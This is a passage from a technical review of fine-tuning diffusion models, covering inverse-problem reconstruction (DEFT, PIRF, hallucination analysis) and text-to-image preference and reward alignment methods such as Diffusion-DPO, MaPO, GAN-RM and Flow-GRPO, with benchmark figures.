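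DEFT's lead was larger on nonlinear tasks. In one, the measurement doubles the brightness values and clips them. DEFT reached 28.51 dB and RED-diff 25.23, but DPS reached only 7.94 and often returned black images, because clipped pixels give a gradient of zero. No method did well at phase retrieval, where the measurement records the strength of each spatial frequency but not its position. An image classifier recognised only 13.1% of DEFT's reconstructions on this task. A flipped picture fits the measurement as well as the original, and in some reconstructions a single colour channel was flipped.

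DEFT took 3.9 hours to train for inpainting and another 1.2 hours to reconstruct the 1,000 test images. DPS took 30.7 hours to reconstruct the same images, and RED-diff took 7.9. At the reported speeds, DEFT's total time, including training, becomes shorter than DPS's after about 150 images, RED-diff's after about 600 and ΠGDM's after about 2,400. DDRM is faster than DEFT for any number of images.

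DEFT needed few images for inpainting:

| Training images | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 20.87 | 20.99 | 22.11 | 22.18 |
| KID | 1.85 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With ten training images, its KID was already lower than those of ΠGDM and DDRM, and with 200 it was lower than RED-diff's. However, the masks hid only 20 to 30% of each image, and the training images came from the same collection as the base model's. Harder tasks, or images less like those the base model was trained on, may require more training images.

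The results were closer on CT scans, where the measurement was a set of noisy X-ray projections from 60 angles. On chest scans, DEFT reached 35.81 dB, RED-diff 34.95 and DPS 34.16. On abdominal scans, RED-diff scored slightly higher than DEFT, 34.85 dB to 34.73. DEFT took 14 to 16 seconds per image and RED-diff took 70 to 83, partly because DEFT used 100 sampling steps instead of 1,000.

A smaller test on 64 × 64 pictures of flowers was less favourable to DEFT. Fine-tuned on 1,020 images, DEFT about matched DPS on pixel accuracy when filling in a missing patch (26.2 and 26.3 dB). When only a small patch remained and the model had to produce the rest, DPS was better on both pixel accuracy and realism. A model trained from scratch for these tasks on 6,149 images beat both methods, but took about 50 hours to train, compared with 2.5 hours for fine-tuning DEFT.

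DEFT also works outside imaging. On a protein design task that required building a backbone around a given fragment, DEFT solved 10 of 12 problems and DPS solved 5. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 samples succeeded. The average success rate was 9.2% for DEFT, 1.3% for DPS and 24.5% for a model trained specifically for the task.

### Where pairs come from

When A is known, simulated pairs are easy to make, and the same thousand photographs can supply them for many tasks. For example, a program can hide part of each picture for inpainting or shrink it for super-resolution. If the base model's training images are still available, it may not be necessary to collect new ones. Denker and colleagues reused the training images for the abdominal scans and used 3,522 separate images for the chest scans. However, the base model may be unusually accurate on images it was trained on,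 so reusing them may teach the small network too little about the base model's errors.

A new type of measurement normally requires new training. Denker and colleagues partly avoided this in inpainting by training on many masks and giving the network the mask as an input.

In some fields, clean images do not exist. Nobody can photograph the Earth's interior to check a seismic reconstruction, and a complete MRI scan of a moving organ may take too long to be sharp. Researchers can substitute simulations or earlier reconstructions, but these also contain errors. The shortage affects the other two approaches too, because the base model needed clean images to train on. The lack of pairs is a problem specific to paired fine-tuning only when someone else has trained a good base model and its training data are unavailable.

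Pairs are most valuable when A is unknown. Photographs of the same scenes taken with a poor camera and a good one contain information about the poor camera's blur, even if nobody can write a formula for it. DEFT's loss can use such pairs directly, though the network then can't use g. Guidance and likelihood-based training both need the formula. Pairs simulated with the wrong formula don't help, because they contain the same mistake.

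### Training from a single measurement

Denker and colleagues also trained the correction with the stochastic-control loss, which needs one measurement and no clean images. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The measurement consisted of X-ray projections from five angles with 10% noise. The base model had about 3 million parameters and the added network about 70,000.

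Training took about an hour on one graphics card. Direct differentiation, VarGrad and trajectory balance reduced the control loss by about the same amount. The experiment measured that loss and the PSNR of the samples, but did not compare the samples with the exact posterior, so it mainly shows that the optimisation works.

The trained network works only for that measurement, so another digit would require another training run. This takes much longer per image than DEFT, which needs 4.4 seconds for a far larger picture. Denker and colleagues warn that simulating the whole sampler at every update may make the approach infeasible for high-dimensional data. Their later importance fine-tuning method handled super-resolution by training on accepted samples instead.

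### A physical equation as the reward

A likelihood changes with every measurement, but a physical law is the same for every sample, so a single training run can serve all later ones. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIRF*, use this to fine-tune diffusion models that generate physical fields, such as the pressure of a fluid in porous rock. The reward is the negative squared residual, which measures how far a field is from satisfying its equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, the residual at each point is

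∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − 0.01 · ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the velocity at position x and time t. The program estimates these derivatives from neighbouring grid points.

PIRF needs a pretrained model and differentiable code for the residual. The base models were trained on simulated fields, typically 50,000 per equation, but fine-tuning uses none of them. Instead, PIRF generates a complete field, computes its residual, and differentiates through the last one or two sampling steps. Fine-tuning used about 180,000 generated fields and took 15 hours on two A100 GPUs with 80-step sampling, or 5 hours with 20 steps.

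Yuan and colleagues measured the mean squared residual over 1,600 generated fields per equation. The table shows their results with 80 sampling steps, including those for DiffusionPDE, which applies DPS-style guidance.

| Equation | Simulated training data | Base model | DiffusionPDE | PIRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.011 | 0.201 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Darcy flow | 16.4 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
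| Helmholtz | 1.10 | 2.88 | 2.14 | 0.17 |
| Poisson | 1.20 | 4.84 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 14.0 | 206 | 51 | 19.3 |

For four of the five equations, PIRF's residual was lower than that of the simulated training data, but its fields aren't necessarily more accurate than the simulations. The residual is a finite-difference approximation, so even an exact solution can have a nonzero residual on a coarse grid. Reducing the residual below that level may mean fitting the approximation's error.

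A low residual also doesn't guarantee a useful field. A velocity of zero everywhere satisfies Burgers' equation perfectly, so a model trained on the residual alone could in principle produce only that field. Yuan and colleagues saw less extreme forms of reward hacking. When they trained all the layers for a long time on Darcy flow, the residual fluctuated widely and the fields developed unnatural empty regions. On Kolmogorov flow, training without regularisation gave the lowest residual but distorted the swirling pattern of the fluid.

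They used two restraints that need no data. The first is to train only the network's high-resolution layers. The residual depends on neighbouring points, so these layers can correct it while the frozen ones preserve the overall structure. Training only the low-resolution layers did not converge. The second limits how far the weights move from the base model, by averaging weights during training and stopping early. This took 87 seconds per thousand generated fields, compared with about 163 for an explicit penalty during training. The researchers judged realism and variety by looking at the fields, so the evidence for these restraints is much weaker than the evidence for the lower residuals.

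### When the likelihood is exact

Even a correct likelihood can be over-optimised, as the single point at 2 showed in the one-number example. For an image, the known noise level makes this detectable. If a measurement has 10,000 independent values with noise variance 1, the true image leaves a total squared misfit of about 10,000, give or take 140. A reconstruction with a misfit of 5,000 is fitting noise. Exact posterior samples have the same misfit as the true image on average over many measurements. A preference model has no comparable check, because nobody knows what score an ideal picture should get.

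Published tests rarely report this check. DEFT's ImageNet measurements contained no noise, and its CT tests, which did, reported only accuracy scores and time.

Invented detail is harder to detect because it may not affect the likelihood at all. If the measurement averages each block of sixteen pixels, adding a pattern that averages to zero within every block leaves the measurement unchanged, so only the prior determines whether the pattern appears. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates the sampler's update into a step that fits the measurement and one that applies the prior, and identifies the second as a natural place to intervene.

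Some of this error is unavoidable. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, consider all the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement within the noise limits. If two of them differ in a small detail, a method that returns only one gets that detail wrong when the other is the true image. They prove that any method whose answers are consistent with the measurement but too narrowly concentrated will invent small details. They also give an upper limit on the size of false details when a method's answers are both realistic and consistent, and algorithms for estimating how ambiguous a measurement is.

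Images with these false details can still have good overall quality. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned method for reconstructing accelerated MRI scans. Of the accelerated sequences, 95.7% matched or exceeded the quality of standard scans, but 84.8% contained new artifacts. Some of these artifacts looked like signs of disease, which other scans of the same patients ruled out. The study did not test the diffusion methods described here, but it illustrates why a realism score such as KID cannot show that a reconstruction is correct.

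Several posterior samples can reveal the ambiguity if their spread is right. Burns and Fridovich-Keil tested whether it is for DPS and its Gaussian successors by replacing the prior with a finite set of examples. Each example's weight is then proportional to p(y | x), and the correct distribution at every noise level is a mixture of Gaussians that a program can calculate directly.

In three small linear problems, the prior had several peaks but the measurement left only one plausible. ΠGDM and TMPD still produced samples from the other peaks, even though the base score was exact. They overestimated the spread, so some samples moved too far from the region that fitted the measurement, and the prior then determined where they ended up. DPS reached the right mean by the end of sampling, but its variance was wrong.

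With nonlinear measurements, DPS missed some correct peaks and gave others the wrong weight. Increasing ζ made the samples follow the measurement more closely, and tuning it helped in several cases. Setting it too high could collapse the samples onto one peak, which was sometimes absent from the true posterior. These synthetic problems isolate the cause of the errors but do not show how often they occur in real scans. Burns and Fridovich-Keil give the example of an MRI reconstruction that omits a tumour. A radiologist could easily miss the mistake because the raw measurements are Fourier coefficients, which do not look like the body.

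## Text-to-image alignment from preference pairs and real images

Human preferences can't be written as a formula, as the likelihood of a measurement can, so most methods rely on records of people's choices. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) trains the generator on those choices without first fitting a reward model. Many later methods build on its loss or use it as a baseline.

### The Diffusion-DPO loss

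Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred image (the winner) and a rejected one (the loser). The standard source is the dataset that *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) introduced. A user of a public web application writes a prompt, sees two generated images and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image, and the user chooses again. According to *FestDPO* (2026), which applies preference training to generators that need only a few steps, version 2 of the dataset has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts.

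Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from work on language models. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the winner w to the loser l depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

DPO then solves the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

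r(x) = τ · log(p*(x)/p(x)) + τ · log Z

A model that samples from the tilted distribution therefore determines its own reward, up to a constant. DPO puts the model being trained, q, in place of p* and inserts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z is the same for both images because they share a prompt, so it cancels. The loss is the negative log-probability of the choice that the user made:

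−log σ( τ · log(q(w)/p(w)) − τ · log(q(l)/p(l)) )

A diffusion model can't easily compute q(x), because many noisy trajectories end at the same image. Diffusion-DPO assigns the reward to whole trajectories instead. It also can't sample the trajectories by which the model would have reached a given image, so it substitutes ones made by adding noise to that image. Each log-ratio then becomes a difference between two denoising errors. One update works as follows:

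1. Pick a noise level and add noise to both images.
2. Run the trained model and the frozen base model on each noisy image, and compute the squared error of all four noise predictions.
3. For each image, subtract the base model's error from the trained model's error. Call the results d(w) and d(l).
4. Lower the loss −log σ(−β · (d(w) − d(l))), where β combines the temperature with a weight for the noise level.

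Suppose β is 1,000. At the start, the trained and base models are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the trained model's error later becomes 0.0010 lower than the base model's on the winner and 0.0005 higher on the loser, the model gives the user's choice a probability of σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.20. The gradient is proportional to one minus that probability, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence.

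The loss is also 0.20 if the error rises by 0.0010 on the winner and by 0.0025 on the loser. The model has then become worse at producing both images, and the pair contains no information about what it produces instead.

Training generates no images and evaluates no reward, which makes each update cheap. The samples are entirely off-policy.

### Later versions

Diffusion-DPO's substitute trajectories only approximate those the model would follow. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with trajectories from DDIM inversion, which runs a noise-free sampler backwards from the finished image to the noise that would have produced it. The loss then compares the trained and base models' predictions along this path, so it has two terms instead of four.

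PickScore is a preference model fitted to the Pick-a-Pic choices, and some papers multiply its values by 100. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the score rose from 0.223 for the base model to 0.227 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.232 with Inversion-DPO. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), both methods scored 0.212. In a user study, Inversion-DPO won 72.67% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO.

Li and colleagues also report training more than twice as fast. With 20 inversion steps, their model reached 0.2247 after 1,000 updates, while their own run of Diffusion-DPO needed 2,000 to reach 0.2245. These counts exclude the computation for inversion, which takes 20 network runs per image, or 80 in the best version. Their run of Diffusion-DPO also finished below the officially released model's 0.227.

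Other successors change the kind of label. Diffusion-KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each image. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) extracts finer-grained preferences than a single win or loss, still without a reward model. In SPO (step-by-step preference optimisation), the model generates new candidates during training, so *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) leaves it out of its main comparison, where the other methods learn from a fixed dataset.

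### Flawed winners and relative labels

The images in Pick-a-Pic v2 come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, at resolutions of 512 to 768 pixels. The preferred image in each pair was only compared with one other image from these generators, so a model trained on the pairs can learn the flaws that Chen and colleagues point out, such as unnatural colours.

The problem grows as base models improve. *Linear-DPO* (2026) switches to a newer dataset for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium because Pick-a-Pic's resolution and quality may be too low for that model. When Chen and colleagues trained the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on Pick-a-Pic v2 with Diffusion-DPO, its preference scores rose, but its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.09 to 3.96.

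Even a correct preference label doesn't distinguish two excellent images from two bad ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 5 and 4 give the same 73% probability that the first image is preferred as rewards of −4 and −5. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note that two poor images give the model no positive example to learn from, while a choice between two good ones may reveal little about what people want.

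A single label also covers every quality of the image. If the winner has better lighting but the wrong number of people, training encourages both. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) shows that such labels produce conflicting gradients.

Better data can remove much of this difficulty. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the Diffusion-DPO loss that changes how much weight confident and uncertain predictions receive. On Pick-a-Pic v2, this raised the score on GenEval, a test of composition, by 6.87 points over Diffusion-DPO for SD1.5 and 2.32 for SDXL. Li, Wu and colleagues then used recent generators to build a dataset of one million pairs at 1,024 pixels, with categories for aesthetics, prompt agreement, lettering, people and composition. On this dataset, the best weight for the extra term was close to zero, which makes the loss nearly the same as ordinary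 DPO. However, vision–language models labelled the pairs, so the labels include any errors those models made.

### Reference mismatch

A better winning image can be harder to learn from if the base model almost never produces anything like it. If the base model generates a certain kind of image once in a million samples, raising that to about half of samples requires a reward advantage of 13.8τ, because the tilt must multiply the odds by about a million. With a smaller advantage, such images stay rare even if the reward is correct.

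*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the preference data and the base model "reference mismatch". It estimates this mismatch for five tasks on SDXL by comparing the base model's images with the training images in the feature space of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. General preference tuning had the smallest mismatch, and personalisation, which teaches a model to draw a particular dog or object from a few photographs, had the largest.

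Lowering β loosens the tie to the base model, but it often damages image quality. The alternative from Hong and colleagues, MaPO, removes the base model from the loss:

L(w) − (1/β) · log σ( φ(L(w)) − φ(L(l)) ), with φ(L) = (L/(e^L − 1))^β

L is the ordinary diffusion loss on an image. The first term trains the model to produce the winner, and the second favours the winner over the loser. The function φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the loss grows, which limits how much the model can gain by getting worse at producing the loser, whereas Diffusion-DPO puts no limit on that gain.

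To test the effect of mismatch, Hong and colleagues generated new images with FLUX.1-Schnell from 20,000 Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts. They built preference sets for depicting particular cultures, avoiding unsafe images and drawing in a cartoon style, listed here in order of increasing mismatch. They then trained SDXL on increasingly large portions of each set, using MaPO, Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred images. Two vision–language models judged the results.

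On the cultural set, Diffusion-DPO performed about as well as MaPO but improved more slowly. MaPO's lead was larger on safety and largest on cartoons. After training on 5,000 cartoon pairs, MaPO could draw a landscape as a cartoon, while Diffusion-DPO didn't transfer the style properly. This pattern fits the explanation, but the three tasks differ in more than their mismatch, and the same two models that filtered the training images also evaluated the outputs.

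MaPO had less of an advantage in general preference tuning, where the mismatch is small. It matched Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (both 22.9) and scored higher on an aesthetic model (6.34 versus 6.03). It also took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less memory because it doesn't run a second network. But because its loss doesn't include a base model, MaPO no longer optimizes for a tilt of the base distribution, and its diffusion term moves the model towards the preferred images in the dataset.

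### Photographs as the preferred images

Chen and colleagues replace the generated winner with a professional photograph and damage a copy of it to make the loser. They started with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3, a large preference dataset that also contains real images, and kept the 10,475 that passed a colourfulness filter. A saliency network, which finds the parts of a picture that attract attention, then marked the main subject of each photograph. SD1.5's inpainting model redrew that region from the caption, usually badly, so the loser showed the same scene with a flaw such as a malformed face.

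The program discarded pairs in which the two versions had nearly the same PickScore. Of the 4,041 that remained, it kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScore. The whole process takes about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card, even if the program inpaints every photograph before filtering. Nobody compared images by hand for this dataset, though PickScore was itself trained on earlier human choices.

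These pairs have a good winner and a clear difference between the two images, but photographs are far from what SD1.5 normally produces. Chen and colleagues therefore train in two stages.

The first stage uses Diffusion-DRO (Wu et al.), which compares a supplied image with one the current model generates for the same prompt. Training lowers the denoising error on the supplied image and moves the model's predictions on the generated image away from those of a recent copy of itself. When a comparison reaches a set margin, it stops contributing to the loss, which limits overfitting.

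Wu and colleagues tested Diffusion-DRO on SD1.5, using 500 high-scoring generated images from Pick-a-Pic as the positive examples. People preferred the resulting model's images to the base model's in 75% of comparisons. Much of the gain may come from the choice of training images, since supervised fine-tuning on the same 500 was a strong baseline. Diffusion-DRO beat that baseline on PickScore for 71% of prompts and on aesthetics for 58%.

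In the second stage, the partly aligned model becomes the new reference, and training applies the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss to the photographs and their damaged copies. The table shows results on Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts for SD1.5 and on DrawBench prompts for SD3.5-M. The first four scores come from preference models.

| Model and training data | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | HPSv3 | DeQA (quality) | Aesthetic |
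|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 20.65 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| + Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| + photographs, 512 pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 3.06 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| SD3.5-M | 22.42 | 0.79 | 3.30 | 10.03 | 4.09 | 5.44 |
| + Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 3.47 | 10.79 | 3.96 | 5.44 |
| + photographs, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 3.46 | 12.77 | 4.26 | 5.55 |

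The 512 pairs matched or beat the much larger dataset on nearly every measure. The clearest differences are in HPSv3 and image quality, where SD3.5-M improved instead of getting worse. However, HPSv3 comes from the same project as the HPDv3 dataset, so it may favour the photographs.

Only the photograph runs included the first stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The first stage also took considerable computing despite the small dataset. At 256 examples per update, the 1,600 first-stage updates for SD1.5 used each photograph about 800 times, and each use required a new sample from the model.

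Testing the stages separately on SD1.5 shows the effect of reference mismatch. The damaged pairs alone raised PickScore only from 20.65 to 20.74, while the first stage alone raised it to 20.87 and both together to 21.04. But the pairs alone raised image quality from 3.70 to 3.93, while the first stage alone raised it only to 3.75. Comparison with damaged copies seems to improve visual quality even when the model has not yet moved towards the photographs.

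Eighteen people also compared images from SD3.5-M for 60 prompts. Against the base model, the model trained on photographs won 73% of both the anime and the concept-art prompts, so the benefit isn't confined to photographic styles. Against Diffusion-DPO, it won 60% (9 of 15) and 67% (10 of 15), which is too few prompts to establish a difference.

The photographs also helped models that had already been aligned. Chen and colleagues applied their training to SD1.5 after Diffusion-DPO and to SD3.5-M after Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model. Every reported measure improved for both models. In their examples, the extra training restored texture and made the lighting and colours of the Flow-GRPO images more natural. These gains suggest the photographs supply information the original pairs and rewards lacked, though some of the improvement could come from training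 longer.

Other experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the winners may not need to be real. They repeated the procedure on SD1.5 with popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai. The model scored higher on all six measures than it had with the photographs, including 21.57 on PickScore and 4.01 on image quality. The preference models may favour the look of generated images, since they learned largely from such images. But the image-quality score also rose, so well-chosen synthetic images may simply be good examples for this model. Pick-a-Pic images gave higher preference scores than the photographs but left image quality almost unchanged, at 3.68.

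How the losing images were made mattered less. Generating a completely new image from the photograph's caption worked about as well as redrawing the main subject. Increasing the dataset from 256 to 512 pairs helped, but larger sets added little.

### Moving the chosen images into the reward

A reward model can instead learn from a small set of chosen images. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAN-RM, which trains a classifier to distinguish about 500 target images from the generator's own outputs. The classifier adds a small network to CLIP, a pretrained model that relates images and text. The reward is the classifier's confidence that an image belongs to the target set.

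The generator then makes ten images for each prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the winner and loser for DPO, so the target images never appear in the generator's loss. After each round, Liu and colleagues retrain the classifier on the improved generator's outputs.

The ideal version of this reward has a simple form. Let d(x) be the density of the target images and g(x) that of the generated ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives x a probability of d(x)/(d(x) + g(x)) of being a target image. The log-odds are log(d(x)/g(x)). If these log-odds serve as the reward at temperature 1, tilting the generator gives

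g(x) · exp(log(d(x)/g(x))) = d(x)

The tilt reproduces the target distribution exactly, including any bias in the choice of images. In practice, 500 images give only a rough estimate of d, and GAN-RM uses the scores only to rank the generator's samples.

The 500 target images in the main test came from JourneyDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures. On SD1.5, GAN-RM raised the ImageReward score from −0.04 to 0.24, while Diffusion-DPO, trained on about a million human choices, reached 0.18. People preferred GAN-RM's images to the base model's in 74.4% of comparisons. On SDXL, GAN-RM raised ImageReward from 0.79 to 0.89, but Diffusion-DPO reached 1.03. The target images may help a stronger base model less.

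Generating images takes most of the computing. For SD1.5, Liu and colleagues spent 24 hours generating images on four graphics cards and 2 hours training the model.

The reward depends only on the image, not the prompt, so it can't detect when a good-looking picture shows the wrong thing. This may explain why agreement with the prompt, as measured by CLIP, fell from 0.698 to 0.591 in the safety experiment, which used safe images as the target set. The rate of inappropriate images from SD1.5 fell from 42% to 18% in the same experiment.

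GAN-RM's alignment stage would need no real training data if the classifier were trained once and then frozen. But GAN-RM retrains the classifier every round, which uses the target images again.

### One image with two prompts

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Text Preference Optimization, which keeps the image fixed and varies the prompt. A language model rewrites the image's caption so that some visible detail is false, for example by changing "three trees" to "five trees" or "inside" to "outside". The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but it compares the denoising errors for the same image under the correct and false captions.

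This method needs captioned images but no image pairs or human comparisons. The main experiment fine-tuned SD1.5 on a million synthetic captioned images, first with the ordinary diffusion loss and then with the new loss. On the PartiPrompts test set, the model beat the original on ImageReward for 74% of prompts after the first stage and 79% after the second. When the second stage instead used Diffusion-DPO, with images generated from the false captions as the losers, the win rate fell to 65%.

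Comparing captions for the same image mainly teaches the model to follow the prompt, since it doesn't show which of two pictures looks better. When Xian and colleagues trained on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, their version of DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on most measures. Their version of KTO followed prompts better than Diffusion-KTO but did worse on two preference models, whose scores it could learn to raise only indirectly. Before they limited the size of the term for false captions, training also damaged image quality after a few updates.

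### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Pick-a-Pic's users chose to join an online image-making community, and *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that their prompts and tastes may not match other people's. A fixed dataset also becomes less useful as generators improve. Xian and colleagues point out that preferences collected for SD1.5 may not work for Stable Diffusion 3, so new ones might have to be collected. Much of the evidence for the methods above comes from the 2022 model SD1.5, so the methods' gains on current generators could be quite different.

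Fixed pairs also don't allow exploration. If training introduces a new fault, such as oversmoothed skin, no pair will include a rejected image with that fault unless an older generator happened to produce one. Diffusion-DRO and GAN-RM partly solve this by comparing the supplied images with the model's latest samples. CRAFT goes further by training on samples selected from the model's own output. A reward can also guide exploration, with real images used only for regularisation, as in the method of Ye and colleagues.

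Generating new samples helps only if they differ enough to compare. Wu and colleagues found that SPO did not improve a model already fine-tuned on their 500 selected images. They attribute this to reduced variation among that model's samples. The supplied images can also limit what counts as an improvement. GAN-RM's ideal reward gives a low score to any picture unlike its 500 targets, even one that people would prefer to all of them.

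## Text-to-image alignment from the reward alone

Unlike a fixed set of preference pairs, a reward function can score any image, including one the model has just generated. Two families of methods therefore train on prompts and a reward, without outside images. Policy-gradient methods use only the reward's value. The model generates several images, and training makes the steps that produced the higher-scoring ones more probable. Reward-gradient methods also compute how the reward changes with each pixel and backpropagate this information to update the generator's weights. They tend to learn faster, but they can't use a program that counts objects or reads lettering, because such a program has no useful derivative.

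### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A policy gradient needs the log-probability of whatever the model did, and a diffusion model can't easily compute that for a finished image. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes it for each denoising step instead. The prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image form the situation, and the slightly cleaner image that follows is the decision. A stochastic sampler draws that image from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the network, so the log-probability of one step is

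−‖x_next − mean‖² / (2 · variance) + constant

The reward arrives only after the last step, and training applies REINFORCE to the whole trajectory. DPOK, which Fan and colleagues published in the same year, adds a KL penalty for moving away from the base model.

Neither method differentiates the reward, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both as unstable beyond small prompt sets (for example, fewer than 100 prompts). Most newer generators add another obstacle because they are flow models with noise-free samplers. Their sampling steps have no Gaussian from which to compute a probability, and only the starting noise provides variation to learn from.

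Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by making the sampler stochastic during training. At each step of length Δ, their sampler adds noise of variance σ²Δ and a push of ½σ²Δ along the score. The push offsets the spreading effect of the noise, so in continuous time the distribution of noisy images at every noise level stays the same. With clean images at time 0 and pure noise at time 1, the noise schedule is

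σ = a · √(t/(1 − t))

where a is a number the user sets. At a = √2 this is the memoryless schedule from *Adjoint Matching*, and smaller values bring back the bias from the starting noise.

### The group-relative advantage

Flow-GRPO takes its update from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, and each image receives an advantage:

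advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For text rendering, the reward is max(0, 1 − e/n), where e is the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering and n is the length of the requested text. Suppose a prompt asks for a sign with ten characters, and the model makes four images whose rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
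|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits needed | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | 1.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

Training makes every step that led to image 1 more probable and every step that led to the others less probable. Images 2 and 3 have some correct letters, but their rewards are below the group's average. GRPO uses this average as the REINFORCE baseline, so it needs no second network to predict the reward.

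Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's units. A group with rewards of 0.90, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.82 gets the same advantages as the group in the table. This makes different rewards easy to combine, but it also means that trivial differences in reward affect training as strongly as large ones.

The program may update the model several times on the same images, so it tracks the ratio of each step's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated the image. Once the ratio moves a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, that step stops contributing to the gradient. If the program generates new images before every update, the ratio is always 1. GRPO then reduces to a policy gradient with a KL penalty, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out.

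Generating the images takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards. The 10-step images look worse, but their relative scores are still informative. Memory is a smaller problem because the noisy images stay fixed after sampling, which lets the program compute the gradient for one step at a time.

DanceGRPO appeared in the same month and applies the same update to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the flow model FLUX and two video generators. Xue and colleagues give all the images in a group the same starting noise, because varying it led to instability and reward hacking in video. They train on a subset of the denoising steps and leave out the KL penalty by default. When they use several reward models, they compute an advantage for each and add them. They used more than 10,000 prompts and 8 H800 GPUs for Stable Diffusion, 32 GPUs for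 the flow-based image models and 64 for text-to-video.

HPS-v2.1, a preference model, served as both the training reward and the evaluation metric in a comparison of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The base model scored 0.239, DPO 0.241, DDPO 0.297, ReFL (a reward-gradient method) 0.357 and DanceGRPO 0.365. DDPO and DanceGRPO are both policy gradient methods that use the same information, so the gap between them suggests that DanceGRPO's group comparison and other changes matter a great deal.

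GRPO still assigns credit crudely, giving every step in a trajectory the same advantage even when an early step placed the objects correctly and a late one ruined the texture. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues describes several remedies. BranchGRPO generates images that share their early steps and then branch, so differences in reward come from the steps after the branch. It improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%. DenseGRPO predicts the clean image at each step, scores the prediction and credits the step with the change in score. This gives more detailed feedback but takes more reward evaluations, and the predictions from early steps are blurry.

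### Passing the reward's gradient to the generator

A neural reward model can be differentiated, so it provides a gradient for every pixel as well as a score for the image. The chain rule carries this gradient back through the sampler to the generator's weights. In the one-number example, a gradient of this kind was about 22 times as sample-efficient as plain REINFORCE. For a large model, however, differentiating through dozens of sampling steps takes too much memory, and the gradient can grow uncontrollably.

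ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with the ImageReward model in 2023, backpropagates through only one run of the network. It samples without gradients to a randomly chosen late step, predicts the clean image from there, and backpropagates the reward through that prediction. DRaFT (Clark and colleagues, also 2023) backpropagates through the ordinary sampler. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that DRaFT becomes computationally demanding and unstable beyond five steps. The DRaFT-LV variant uses only the last step, but adds noise to the finished image several times and combines the resulting gradients to lower their variance.

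These shortcuts leave out the early steps, which largely determine the layout. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows examples where models trained with ReFL and DRaFT-LV keep nearly the same layout as the base model, even when the prompt requires a different one.

Adjoint matching provides a training signal for the early steps because it carries the reward's gradient backwards along the trajectory to compute its regression targets. Each backward step requires differentiating through the frozen base model, which is a large network.

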